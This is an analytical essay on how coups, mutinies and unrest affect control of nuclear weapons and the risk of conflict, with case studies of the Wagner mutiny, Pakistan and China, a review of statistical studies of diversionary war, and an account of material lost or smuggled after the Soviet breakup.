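On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary company, turned his fighters against Russia's military leadership. By the next morning they held the army's southern headquarters in Rostov, and a convoy was driving towards Moscow. Prigozhin wanted to remove Sergei Shoigu, the defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff. By most accounts, Shoigu, Gerasimov and Vladimir Putin each held one of Russia's three launch consoles, so a successful mutiny would have changed who held two of them.

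Part of the convoy turned east, towards the nuclear storage site Voronezh-45. In *Wagner fighters neared Russian nuclear base during revolt* (2023), Reuters journalists traced its route from videos and interviews with residents. The fighters clashed with Russian forces at the first village, then covered about 90 kilometres without resistance and drove through a town with a military air base. Reuters traced the convoy only as far as Talovaya, roughly 100 kilometres from the storage site, where a resident filmed at least 75 vehicles. The fighters shot down a Russian helicopter that had fired on the column. One resident said the fighters stayed until Sunday and then went back south, according to The Moscow Times (2023).

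Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, told Reuters that some Wagner fighters went on to the Voronezh-45 nuclear base, hoping to seize Soviet-era nuclear devices small enough to carry in a backpack. He said that only the doors of the storage facility stopped them. His agency repeated the claim in *Wagnerites Had Intention to Capture Nuclear Weapon and Reached ‘Voronezh-45’ Nuclear Base* (2023). Budanov offered no evidence, and Ukraine had an obvious interest in making Russia look unable to guard its weapons.

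An anonymous source close to the Kremlin partly supported him, saying that Wagner fighters had entered "a zone of special interest". Another source said the Kremlin's alarm had hastened the deal that ended the mutiny that evening. The White House said it had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. It had reasons to sound calm, but Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists said American satellites would probably have detected any attempt to move weapons. He also doubted that Voronezh-45 held any backpack devices. His colleague Matt Korda said anyone who stole a warhead would have to finish assembling it and unlock it, which would require help from the directorate that guards the arsenal.

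The Wagner fighters certainly drove towards the Voronezh-45 base, but there is no good evidence that they reached it. They may not have been heading for it, since they could have left the highway to avoid the forces waiting there. An explosion left a crater in another road to the base, which Reuters treats as a sign that the army was blocking access. But that road also branches off the Moscow highway, so the army may have been trying to keep Wagner from spreading out.

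The behaviour of ordinary Russian units is more worrying. A security source told Reuters that two formations did not act on orders to stop Wagner. Some officers sympathised with Prigozhin, and others assumed he was acting for the Kremlin until Putin denounced him on television at ten in the morning. Putin's genuine broadcast therefore helped settle whom the army should obey, less than three weeks after hackers had aired a fake address by him. If nuclear guards had been as unsure as these units, they might have had to decide for themselves whether to let an armed column through.

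Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, said that the United States had seen no change in Russia's nuclear posture and had not changed its own. Joe Biden publicly denied any American or NATO involvement in the mutiny, and Kim and Madhani (2023) reported that he and his allies wanted to avoid giving Putin an excuse to blame the West. The public evidence that Russia's nuclear posture did not change consists largely of statements by American officials, who had good intelligence but could not publish it.

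### Pakistan's army and the nuclear files

Pakistani leaders have lost power through coups, a plane crash, presidential dismissals and a parliamentary vote. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who helped run the country's nuclear organisation, concludes in a chapter of the volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais that political turmoil never disrupted control of the nuclear programme. He relies partly on interviews with generals. But his chapter also describes control passing from civilians to the army.

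| Date | Change of power | Who ran the nuclear programme afterward |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | General Zia-ul-Haq overthrows Prime Minister Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto | Zia, through his chief of staff |
| August 1988 | Zia and several senior generals die in a plane crash | President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, with the army chief |
| July 1993 | The army chief presses the president and prime minister to resign | Army headquarters |
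| October 1999 | General Pervez Musharraf overthrows Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif | Musharraf, through the Strategic Plans Division |
| 2008 | An elected government takes office and Musharraf resigns | The same division, later under an authority chaired by the prime minister |

Pakistan had no finished nuclear weapon when Zia overthrew Bhutto, so the coup changed who would control the future arsenal. Bhutto had kept the generals out of nuclear decisions, though the army lent the programme buildings, equipment and staff. Zia moved nuclear affairs from the prime minister's office to his chief of staff's. He suspected that the head of the atomic energy commission was loyal to Bhutto, and told the intelligence agencies to watch for spies and saboteurs.

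By the time Zia died, Pakistan had enough material to assemble a few devices at short notice. General Mirza Aslam Beg, the new army chief, could have declared martial law but let the chairman of the Senate become president, as the constitution required. When Benazir Bhutto, the former prime minister's daughter, won the election that followed, Beg offered her the army's support on four conditions. They included that she back the president, who had helped oversee the nuclear programme since the 1970s, and that she not interfere in the army's internal affairs.

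Bhutto later said that the president and the army never fully informed her about the nuclear programme. Beg told Feroz Hassan Khan that scientists briefed her in detail and that she agreed to limits on the programme in 1989. Both Bhutto and Beg had reputations to defend. But Khan writes that the president and army chief became reluctant to share secrets with her after the CIA's director briefed her on Pakistan's programme in Washington that year. Even on this friendly account, an elected prime minister had less access to nuclear secrets than her army chief.

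In 1993 Pakistan's departing president did not trust the interim government and gave the nuclear files to the army chief. Major General Ziauddin took charge of them at army headquarters. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to dismiss Pervez Musharraf as army chief while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka, and named Ziauddin, by then head of the main intelligence agency, to replace him. Troops loyal to Musharraf seized power within hours. For part of that day two men could claim to be army chief, the post on which nuclear control depended, until the other generals backed Musharraf. In *What Happens When a Nuclear Weapons State Faces a Coup*, an article for 19FortyFive, the political scientist Robert Farley writes that the lines of authority over nuclear weapons "remained unchallenged", which is true of the outcome but not of the hours when the post was disputed. No published account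 describes any movement of nuclear weapons during those hours.

Feroz Hassan Khan credits a national consensus on nuclear policy for keeping Pakistan's nuclear programme steady. However, Pakistanis have often disagreed about who can order the bomb's use, even while agreeing that the country should have it. The army's unity probably mattered more. Power changed hands many times, but the army never divided into rival forces that each claimed the arsenal. Still, the army's control did not guarantee good oversight. Feroz Khan acknowledges that divided authority in the 1990s made it easier for the scientist A. Q. Khan to sell nuclear technology abroad.

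His account of the 2001–2002 military standoff with India raises another doubt. He writes that the new command authority made sure that Pakistan deployed no nuclear weapons, but also that the Strategic Plans Division dispersed "nuclear assets" into silos. Pakistani officers may have seen this as purely protective, but an Indian analyst could have seen it as the start of a deployment.

### Imran Khan's removal and the cloned voice

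In April 2022, Imran Khan became the first Pakistani prime minister to lose office in a no-confidence vote. He accused the United States of arranging his removal with local collaborators. *Losing Facts to Fiction*, a study for the United States Institute of Peace (Mir and Siddiqui 2022), reports Gallup Pakistan polls in which the share of the public who believed the United States had a role in his removal rose from 36 per cent that April to 46 per cent in June.

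Mir and Siddiqui found little evidence for the accusation, though a Pakistani diplomatic cable that The Intercept published in 2023 records an American official suggesting that relations would improve if the vote succeeded. The cable shows that Washington was displeased with Khan, but not that it plotted to remove him. The ten-point rise came before convincing AI fakes were common. Khan's speeches and a popular hashtag spread the claim, so a large part of the public came to doubt the new government's legitimacy without the use of AI.

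At a rally a few days after the vote, Khan asked whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons were safe with the people who had replaced him. The army's spokesman replied that the nuclear programme did not depend on any one person. There is no public evidence that Pakistan changed the status of its nuclear forces, though outsiders would probably not know about small changes.

A month earlier, on 9 March, the day after the opposition filed its no-confidence motion, India launched a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Khan was fighting for his political survival and could have used the incident to rally the country, but Pakistan protested and demanded an investigation rather than escalating. India later dismissed three air force officers. The incident counts against diversionary theory, though one case cannot disprove it and Khan may have had little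 say in the response.

Mir and Siddiqui also found that many Pakistanis overestimate their country's arsenal. In a phone survey of 2,373 people that began in December 2020, about 62 per cent wrongly thought that Pakistan could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons within minutes. This belief might lead the public to press leaders to take risks, but the survey did not measure such pressure. The sample was 84 per cent male, because the survey reached only people with mobile phones and women were less likely to answer.

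After paramilitary troops arrested Khan in May 2023, crowds broke into army headquarters and burned a senior commander's house in Lahore. The army dismissed three officers, including a lieutenant general, for failing to protect its property. The episode showed that rioters could attack the army, which guards the country's nuclear weapons, although there are no public reports of rioters near a nuclear site.

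Khan went to prison that August. In December his party held an online rally and played a speech of about four minutes in a computer-generated copy of his voice, based on notes he had passed to his lawyers. The party labelled the voice as AI. It used the clone again after the February 2024 election, when candidates it supported won more seats than any single party. The speech let Khan reach his followers from jail, but he was already very popular, and nobody has shown that it won votes or brought people into the streets. The precedent may matter more, because supporters who are used to hearing Khan through software would find it harder to recognise a forged call for an uprising.

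### Pakistan's new command law

The 27th Amendment of November 2025 wrote into Pakistan's constitution much of the power the army already had. Chatham House describes it as formalising a "hybrid" system of civilian and military government that began in 2018. South Asian Voices, a policy site, says the proposal came after the fighting with India in May 2025.

A Pakistani prime minister who lost confidence in the new nuclear commander would probably need the army chief's help to replace him. Under a 2025 National Assembly bill, the prime minister appoints the commander on the army chief's recommendation. The commander must be an army general and may serve another three-year term, according to The Express Tribune. No court can hear a challenge to the appointment, and the army's usual rules on retirement and removal do not apply. Asim Munir, the army chief, has lifelong immunity from prosecution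 as a five-star officer, the EUAA reports.

The prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority, so The Wire, an Indian news site, exaggerates Munir's legal power when it says that the amendment "fully centralises" nuclear authority in him. It also wrongly says that he heads the National Strategic Command, which General Aamer Raza took over on 27 July 2026 (The Express Tribune, *General Syed Aamer Raza assumes office as the first Commander*, 2026). The army chief does have considerable influence over whoever holds that post, because he recommends the commander and can recommend another term. Asia Times therefore understates the post's importance when it calls it "organizational housekeeping".

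The two laws that followed on 20 August were not on the National Assembly's original agenda, and the cabinet approved them only that morning (Manab Zamin, *পাকিস্তানের সামরিক কমান্ডে বড় রদবদল, নেপথ্যে কী?*, 2026, a Bengali version of an Al Jazeera explainer). The Senate passed both bills the same day (News Makers, *Senate and National Assembly Approve Key Defence Bills for 2026*, 2026). According to Rickenstorf's *Munir Consolidates Control Through Pakistan’s New Defence Laws* (2026), the laws strengthened Munir's position across the armed forces and the strategic command.

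A single army chain of command would be little help in a dispute over who is army chief, like the one in 1999. That post now carries authority over all three services and influence over the choice of nuclear commander, so rival generals would have more reason to fight over it. The published laws concern offices and appointments and do not show whether Pakistan has changed where it keeps its warheads or how quickly it could use them.

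### The removal of China's generals

Xi Jinping has faced no public challenge comparable to Prigozhin's, but he has removed many of the officers responsible for China's nuclear weapons. In July 2023 he replaced the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. The new commander, Wang Houbin, came from the navy. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled Wang too, along with eight other senior officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior general on the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its joint staff. Of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022, only Xi and one general remained.

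The government cites corruption and disloyalty. Outsiders disagree about whether the removals show that Xi is secure enough to dismiss anybody or that he fears his own generals, and both could be true. The pattern fits the theory that leaders who distrust their officers tighten control of the arsenal, but Chinese secrecy makes it impossible to tell whether launch procedures have changed.

The evidence about the condition of the Chinese missiles is mixed. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel and some silos with faulty lids. That September the Rocket Force successfully fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, its first such test there in more than 40 years. The purge had therefore not prevented a difficult launch, though one test is weak evidence about the rest of the force. There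 is no public evidence that the United States changed its nuclear posture in response to the purge.

The turnover may do more harm to communication. When Milley phoned Li Zuocheng, Li held the post that Liu later held. In a future scare, an American general might reach a counterpart who was new to the job or too afraid of being accused of disloyalty to speak frankly.

### Officers as a check on the leader

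Schlesinger's reported warning and Milley's meeting raise the question of whether officials should quietly guard against a leader they distrust. The case for this is strongest where one person can order a launch. A few minutes' delay could prevent an irreversible mistake. The Chatham House study of close calls found that individuals had averted disaster by disobeying instructions. A second official can also catch a forged report or a false warning that has fooled the first.

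There is little evidence that these checks work. Neither Nixon nor Trump is known to have given a reckless nuclear order, so nobody knows whether the officers would have stopped one. Officials who act for a weakened president can also increase the danger, as when Nixon's advisers raised the nuclear alert in October 1973.

Critics object that an informal check depends on someone without legal authority deciding that the leader is unfit. Kissinger, as secretary of state, had no place in the military chain of command, and Milley acknowledged that by law he had none either. The Soviet coup leaders of 1991 also claimed that their president could not govern. A commander privately told to ignore the president cannot reliably tell a conscientious official from a plotter. If two officials give opposite instructions, the check could cause the split in command that it was supposed to prevent.

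How much such checks weaken deterrence depends on the threat. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from nuclear retaliation would be 50 times the gain an attacker hoped for. Attacking would then make sense only if the chance of retaliation were below 2 per cent. If officers might refuse one retaliatory order in ten, the chance would still be about 90 per cent, and deterrence would hardly weaken. A threat to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally is much less believable to begin with. If a rival put the chance of such a first strike at 3 per cent, and doubts about the officers cut it to 1.5 per cent, attacking the ally could start to look worthwhile.

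Milley's calls to Li are easier to defend than a secret veto would be. He made the first at the defense secretary's direction, and other officials listened to both. Reassuring a frightened rival lowers the risk that it will strike first and does not require disobeying the president. His remark about phoning before an attack is harder to justify, because Li could have taken it as a promise that Milley had no authority to make.

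A law requiring a second official's consent for a first strike would avoid much of the ambiguity, since commanders would know in advance whose approval they needed. It would work only if the second official were independent of the first. In Pakistan, the army has long been a check on civilian leaders, but the officers best placed to question an army chief's nuclear decision now owe their posts largely to him.

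## Statistical studies of domestic unrest and international conflict

Political scientists compare thousands of cases to test whether troubled governments start more conflicts than secure ones, which histories of particular crises cannot show. Most of these cases involve countries without nuclear weapons. The results disagree, partly because researchers measure different kinds of domestic trouble.

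### How the studies work

The simplest studies use country-years, such as Argentina in 1982. For each one, the researcher records how much unrest the country had and whether it started a conflict. Other studies use pairs of states, called dyads, which lets the researcher account for distance, alliances and relative strength. In a directed dyad the order matters, so India acting towards Pakistan in 1999 is a separate observation from Pakistan acting towards India, and the researcher can record which state started a dispute. Many researchers leave out pairs such as Bolivia and Nepal, which have almost no opportunity to fight.

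Some researchers measure unrest by counting riots, strikes and demonstrations. Others estimate the risk of a coup from features of the country. The outcome they usually study is the militarised interstate dispute, which can be anything from one state's threat of force against another to full-scale war. A study that finds more disputes therefore hasn't necessarily found more wars. Researchers use regression to estimate how the chance of a dispute changes with unrest when the other recorded factors stay the same, but this cannot show why a leader acted.

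### Coup risk, riots and the choice of target

Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, analysed 70,313 yearly observations of directed pairs of states from 1962 to 2000 and found some of the clearest evidence for diversion. The index of coup risk combined recent coup attempts, the competitiveness of the country's politics, and the number of international non-governmental organisations, a rough measure of civil society's strength. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of coup risk raised the chance of starting a dispute by 72 per cent and the chance of starting a war by 150 per cent. For violent international crises, drawn from a separate dataset, the increase was 252 per cent.

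These are large proportional increases in small probabilities. If a country had a 1 per cent chance of starting a dispute with a particular neighbor in a given year, a 72 per cent increase would raise that chance to about 1.7 per cent. Distance mattered more in Powell's model, in which states whose capitals were 6,000 miles apart were 98 per cent less likely to have a dispute than states that shared a border.

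Powell also studied "coup-proofing", the measures leaders take to protect themselves from their own armies. A leader can create rival armed forces, such as a presidential guard, so that plotters would have to fight to take power. Rival forces make diversion less necessary, and they weaken the regular army, which makes foreign conflict riskier. A leader can also spend more on each soldier. Powell expected dictators to use the money to buy loyalty and democratic governments to use it to build a better army.

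| Change in a state at high risk of a coup, from the 20th to the 80th percentile | Yearly chance of starting a dispute with a given state |
|---|---|
| More separate ground forces able to resist a coup | Falls from 1.1 to 0.32 per cent |
| Stronger paramilitary counterweight to the army | Falls from 2.2 to 1.1 per cent |
| More spending per soldier, in autocracies | Falls from 2.1 to 0.8 per cent |
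| More spending per soldier, in democracies | Rises from 0.14 to 1.5 per cent |

Powell describes the fall in the first row as more than 80 per cent, but the probabilities imply about 71 per cent. Either way, leaders who fear a coup seem to start fewer disputes once they have another way to protect themselves. In a nuclear-armed state, however, rival armed forces are also dangerous, as the Wagner mutiny showed.

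Most of the coup-risk index changes slowly, so results based on it are better evidence that coup-prone countries start more disputes than that a country becomes more aggressive during mass protests in its capital. Powell's explanation also concerns officers rather than protesters, since a foreign mission gives potential plotters something else to do whether or not the public rallies behind the leader.

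Studies that measure unrest more directly have less consistent results, possibly because moderate unrest is the most likely to lead to conflict abroad. A leader facing a few protests has little need for a distraction, while one facing a general uprising may need every soldier at home. If so, a study that tested only for a linear relationship could miss the pattern, because the rise in risk at lower levels of unrest and the fall at higher levels would partly cancel out.

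In a 2017 study, Haynes examined which countries leaders target during domestic unrest. According to Peace Science Digest's *The House Is On Fire, Should We Go To War?*, Haynes found that during riots, strikes and demonstrations, leaders were more likely to start disputes with stronger states. They tended to avoid traditional enemies, and their targets were slightly farther away than usual. Leaders who mainly wanted to unite the public against a familiar enemy would probably choose a hated neighbor. Picking a stronger opponent fits better with gambling for resurrection.

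The Peace Science Digest goes too far in calling this finding proof of what leaders want. Powerful states might, for example, criticise a crackdown on protesters and provoke the government into a quarrel that it had not planned as a distraction. The finding is also hard to apply to South Asia, because India's greater strength makes it a likely target for Pakistan, while being Pakistan's neighbor and oldest enemy makes it an unlikely one.

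*Deciding to Divert* (Feeney 2012), a University of Tennessee dissertation, compared democracies with several kinds of dictatorship between 1946 and 2000. The effect of unrest varied by type of government, but the results only partly matched Feeney's predictions. Feeney points out that leaders can respond to unrest with repression, concessions or resignation instead of diversion, and that most studies leave out these alternatives.

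### The cases that should fit the theory best

*The Limits of Diversion* (Fravel, 2010) examines two cases that diversionary theory ought to explain easily: Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 and Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974. If the theory fails in these cases, it is less likely to explain those where the leader had weaker domestic motives. Fravel found little support for it in either case. Turkey had a strong foreign motive for invading, because a coup backed by Greece's military rulers had overthrown the president of Cyprus five days earlier.

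Argentine records declassified in 2012 support Fravel's doubts. Within a year of the war, an official commission had questioned the junta's members, military planners and diplomats under oath and asked them directly about diversion. *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, 2019) uses this testimony to argue that the junta was reacting to Argentina's long decline and to the loss of territory it considered its own. The paper draws on prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger gambles to recover a loss than to make a gain.

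The testimony was secret, so the officers had less reason to perform for the public, but they had just lost a war and had good reason to deny starting it to save their own careers. Schenoni and colleagues argue instead that the junta took such a risk partly because it was a small group cut off from ministries and intelligence agencies that might have challenged its thinking. The same isolation could affect a nuclear-armed dictatorship whether or not anyone was protesting.

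Research on China is just as divided. Brookings' *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* estimates that diversion may account for up to 40 per cent of the conflict China's government initiates with the United States. But Fravel (2023) argues in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War* that Chinese leaders have rarely, if ever, started a conflict purely as a diversion. Both could be right, because China and the United States have not fought a war since Korea, so the 40 per cent must consist mostly of hostility short of war.

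China has become more accommodating under domestic pressure. It has settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, often with substantial compromises. Fravel (2005), in *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation*, argues that leaders are more willing to compromise when they face internal threats to the regime. A government fighting a rebellion near its border may want its neighbor's help. In a later article, Fravel warns that turmoil can also make Chinese leaders feel weak and react more sharply to challenges from abroad. For a rival government, provoking China during a domestic crisis could therefore be more dangerous than leaving it alone.

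Domestic discontent may not lead the public to push for war. *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?* describes a survey experiment on Chinese citizens that tested whether discontent over the coronavirus or a slowing economy increases support for an aggressive foreign policy. The experiment found no evidence that it does.

### Why the results conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different domestic threats. Generals plotting a coup and students blocking a road might both worry a president, but they call for different responses. A border clash could occupy the generals without affecting the students. Threats against another state, clashes and wars also place very different burdens on a leader, so a study of threats can find diversion where a study of wars does not.

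The direction of causation is also uncertain. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during prolonged conflict with another state. This weakens the argument that leaders who fear their generals should avoid war. It also complicates the statistics, because a leader who successfully used a conflict to prevent a coup may look secure in later years of data. Foreign governments can also obscure the motive by avoiding disputes with a leader they expect to start a conflict.

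Powell's averages and Fravel's cases conflict less than they seem to. If coup risk causes 72 per cent more disputes, there would be 172 disputes where there would otherwise have been 100, and coup risk would account for only 72 of the 172, or 42 per cent. Most disputes started by insecure leaders would then have other causes, so two cases without diversion would be unsurprising. But Fravel chose cases that were supposed to be among the best examples of diversion, so finding no diversion in them casts more doubt on the theory than finding none in two randomly chosen cases would.

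### What changes when the state has nuclear weapons

Powell's model did not treat nuclear-armed states separately, so its results mostly describe countries that could not have started a nuclear war. Other researchers have studied whether nuclear weapons make the states that own them more aggressive, usually without considering unrest.

Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs of states. An earlier study, which used different methods, had implied that they were 2.7 million times less likely. Such an extreme figure usually means that one group in the data had no wars, which pushes the model's estimate of that group's chance of war towards zero. Bell and Miller also found that pairs in which only one state had nuclear weapons were more prone to minor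 conflict, though not to war. They suggest that states take on wider interests after acquiring the weapons, which gives them more to dispute.

*Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalysed Bell and Miller's data with other methods and found no robust evidence that nuclear weapons embolden their owners. The original result depended heavily on including every pair of states in the world and on pooling them as if they differed only in the factors the model recorded. The more reliable finding was that other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed states in military disputes.

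A made-up example shows how pooling can mislead. A great power starts four disputes in the decade before it acquires nuclear weapons and four in the decade after. A small country that never acquires them starts one dispute in each decade. The average is four disputes per decade with nuclear weapons and two without, so the weapons seem to double the number of disputes, even though the great power started as many before it had them as after.

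The dispute is not settled. *Nuclear weapons, existential threats, and the stability-instability paradox* reports nearly the opposite result for pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 2001, finding that the ability to threaten another state's existence emboldened attackers but did not deter attacks. The results may differ partly because the studies compare different pairs of states, and nuclear weapons may do less to deter a state that also has them. Bailo and Goldsmith, in *No paradox here?*, also criticise pooling all pairs of states.

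In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) think earlier results were mixed because researchers overlooked indirect conflict. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in it. If indirect conflict includes backing rebels inside a rival's territory, nuclear rivalry could cause domestic upheaval. Researchers who found unrest and nuclear tension together would then have to work out which came first.

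No published study appears to test whether unrest makes nuclear-armed states, as a group, more likely to start conflicts. Some studies cover single countries, such as the work on China and *Israeli Military Actions and Internalization-externalization Processes* (Sprecher and DeRouen, 2002), but they cannot easily separate the effect of a country's nuclear weapons from that of its other characteristics. Two other studies come closer by examining nuclear status together with some feature of domestic politics.

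Asghar (2025), in *Nuclear weapons and interstate conflict behavior*, found that nuclear weapons were associated with less conflict where civilian control of the military was strong and with more where it was very weak, according to a summary from Asghar's former department at UC Davis, *Recent PhD Dr. Rizwan Asghar publishes article on nuclear weapons*. Asghar calls the evidence "suggestive" and illustrates the argument with Pakistan. Few other nuclear-armed states have had such weak civilian control, so it is hard to tell whether the result reflects the army's power or Pakistan's long conflict with India. Weak civilian control is also different from unrest, since an army can dominate a country for years with little public protest.

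Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, studied the risk of someone using nuclear weapons without the leaders' permission. Sanaei scored each nuclear-armed state from 0 to 5, with one point each for volatile relations between civilians and the military, irregular changes of government, poor warning systems, a lack of backup communications, and threats that require a fast response. States with higher scores were less often the targets of disputes, presumably because attackers feared an uncontrolled launch. They were also less likely to respond in kind when targeted, which Sanaei attributes to their own leaders' fear of losing control of the weapons.

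If this is right, instability could make a nuclear-armed state more cautious. Sanaei started with more than a million yearly observations of pairs of states, but only a few of the states had nuclear weapons. In 2000, six of the eight nuclear-armed states scored 0 or 1, India scored 2 and Pakistan scored 5, so the result may depend largely on Pakistan. The scores are also subjective, as Sanaei acknowledges. Russia received only 1 point, nine years after coup leaders in Moscow took away the Soviet president's launch console. A second method, which estimated the risk from the states' behavior, gave similar results but still put Pakistan in the highest category.

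This kind of caution could offset the danger that Powell found. The chance that an insecure leader starts a dispute that turns nuclear is the chance that the leader starts one multiplied by the chance that it then turns nuclear, which nobody has measured. If insecurity raised the first chance by 72 per cent and left the second unchanged, the overall risk would also rise by 72 per cent, but the risk would stay the same if insecurity also made leaders careful enough to cut the second chance by about 42 per cent.

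### Why zero nuclear uses settle little

Researchers cannot directly measure the risk that a crisis will lead to nuclear use, because no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That record puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. If each of *n* independent crises carries a risk *p*, the chance that all of them pass without nuclear use is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three and treat 3/*n* as a 95 per cent upper bound on the risk.

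If nuclear-armed states had been through 30 leadership crises, to take an illustrative number, the upper bound would be 3/30, or 10 per cent for each crisis. The table shows that such a record would rule out little.

| Risk of nuclear use in each crisis | Chance that 30 crises all pass safely | Chance of at least one use in the next 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 97 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 74 per cent | 10 per cent |
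| 5 per cent | 21 per cent | 40 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 4 per cent | 65 per cent |

The record is barely compatible with a 10 per cent risk but easily compatible with a 1 per cent risk, which would still be alarming. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 per cent would require about 3,000 uneventful crises.

Real crises are not independent, either. Pakistan's changes of leader between 1977 and 2008 all involved the same army, and the American crises of 1974 and 2021 took place under the same basic rule that the president alone can order a launch. If a safeguard works in one crisis, it will probably work in the next one like it, so the second success adds less information. In an extreme case, the 30 crises might fall into ten groups of three, with every crisis in a group bound to end the same way. There would then be only ten independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to about 30 per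 cent. The risk also changes over time, because governments sometimes fix a weakness after a scare, and new weapons or leaders can create others.

The record is even less useful for judging whether upheaval makes nuclear use more likely. Nuclear-armed states have together possessed the weapons for roughly 500 years, most of them without a leadership crisis. Treating 500 calm years as independent trials gives an upper bound on the chance of nuclear use of 0.6 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent for each of the 30 crises. A count of zero nuclear uses is consistent with crises being far more dangerous than calm years, equally dangerous or safer.

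Researchers could learn more from events short of nuclear use, such as raised alerts, warheads leaving storage and explicit nuclear threats, which are frequent enough to be counted, at least in principle. But governments hide many of these events, and outsiders are more likely to hear about an alert during a crisis, when journalists and foreign intelligence agencies are watching closely. Unrest could therefore seem to cause alerts only because it draws attention to them.

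## Whether domestic upheaval spreads nuclear weapons

Researchers can study proliferation more directly than nuclear use, because states have built nuclear weapons, inherited them and sold the means to make them. Upheaval could contribute to proliferation if a collapsing government loses control of weapons or material, if an insecure ruler wants a bomb for protection, or if allies seek their own weapons because their protector's politics look unreliable.

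### The weapons the Soviet Union left behind

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus still had long-range nuclear weapons on their soil. Ukraine's share would have been the third-largest arsenal in the world.

| State | Long-range warheads, approximately | Last warheads left for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1,900 | June 1996 |
| Kazakhstan | 1,400 | April 1995 |
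| Belarus | 80 | November 1996 |

The new post-Soviet states had custody of the weapons at most, because Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had the best chance of gaining real control, since a bureau in Dnipropetrovsk had designed more than half of the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles. But Nikolai Sokov, in the volume edited by Sokolski and Tertrais, cites doubts that Ukrainian experts could have overridden Moscow's control system, which also let it disable the missiles.

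Ukraine and Kazakhstan used the Soviet nuclear weapons they had inherited to bargain. Kazakhstan's president asked the nuclear powers for security guarantees in 1992. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and other help, and that December Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke the promise by seizing Crimea in 2014 and invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022. If another nuclear-armed state collapsed, whoever inherited its weapons would know this, and might ask for much more or refuse to give them up.

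American money made the agreements easier to reach and carry out. In 1991 Congress created the Nunn–Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and initially let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on it. The programme helped move warheads safely, destroy missiles, guard storage sites and find civilian work for weapons scientists. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb, out of Kazakhstan, where it had been kept in a poorly guarded factory.

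Sokov considers American aid critical in Ukraine's case but doubts that it would be as effective today. In the early 1990s the United States had little competition for influence and far more money than the new states needed. In a future collapse, other governments or even wealthy non-state groups might back rival factions.

The Soviet breakup is the clearest case of upheaval spreading nuclear weapons, since it almost immediately left them in three more countries. The weapons were gone from all three in less than five years, and no warhead is confirmed to have reached anyone outside the former Soviet Union.

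### Stolen uranium and plutonium

Bomb material was harder to keep track of than warheads. Bunn lists 18 thefts or losses of highly enriched uranium or plutonium between 1993 and 2007 that governments confirmed to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Three were accidental losses. Other well-documented cases bring the number of thefts and smuggling cases to about 20.

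Many of the thefts followed a political crisis, though none took place during one. Ten of the 18 incidents date from 1993 to 1995, and they account for about 7.9 of the 8.3 kilograms on the list. Police recovered nearly 3 kilograms of uranium in St Petersburg in March 1994 and another 2.7 kilograms in Prague that December. Investigators believe most of the material came from former Soviet sites. In 1992 an engineer at a plant near Moscow stole 1.5 kilograms in small amounts over several months, while inflation was wiping out Russian wages. Low pay and careless record-keeping are enough to make such a theft possible, even without a riot or coup.

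The list begins in 1993, so it cannot show whether thefts were rarer before the collapse, and it includes only cases that governments chose to confirm. All the uranium on it adds up to well under 25 kilograms, the IAEA's rough measure of the amount needed for one bomb.

The largest suspected theft took place in a stable country. In the 1960s, hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium apparently went missing from a private plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Bunn thinks the plant's senior managers probably gave it to Israel, though nobody has proved this. At the time, American regulators had no security rules for companies that held such material. Between 2005 and 2010, an American team visited a foreign site with a large stock of highly enriched uranium and found no perimeter fence, cameras or intrusion sensors.

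Recent figures are fairly reassuring. The IAEA had recorded 4,626 incidents involving nuclear or other radioactive material by the end of 2025, but only 359 had a known or likely connection to trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Very few involve material that could fuel a bomb, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that incidents with nuclear material continue to decline. The Nunn–Lugar programme probably prevented some thefts, but it is hard to tell how many because Russia's economy recovered while the programme was improving security.

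### The A. Q. Khan network

The most damaging known leak of nuclear technology came from a programme that was working well. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a company involved with centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. In 1976 Prime Minister Zulfiqar Ali Bhutto put him in charge of Pakistan's centrifuge project and promised Khan open-ended funding and direct access to the prime minister.

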